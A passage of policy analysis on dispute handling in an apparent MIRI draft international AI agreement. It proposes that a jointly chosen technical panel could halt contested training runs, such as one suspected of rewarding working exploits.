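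The MIRI draft's procedure for handling complaints has a gap that would most likely affect a cyber dispute. If talks between two governments fail, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, which can order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, but only by consensus. If China accused an American licensee of training on exploits, the council apparently couldn't find a violation or order a surprise inspection of another American site unless the United States agreed. If the United States refused, China could accept the outcome, leave the agreement, or turn to the cyber or military action that the draft allows in extreme cases.

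If either government formally objected, a licence could require the licensee to stop training and lock the weights until a small technical panel had answered a specific question, such as whether the grading program rewards working exploits. The two governments would choose the panel's members before the first licence was issued, and draw a chairperson by lot from a list both had approved. If the panel couldn't agree within, say, ten days, the training run would end.

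This default favours the halt over the licensee, and either country could abuse it to delay the other's work. The parties could limit each government to a few objections a year and give a licensee extra time whenever the panel found an objection baseless. Some useful runs would still end without good reason. Losing a run that takes a few days or weeks, and that the developer can propose again, would do less harm than a dispute that brings down the whole agreement.
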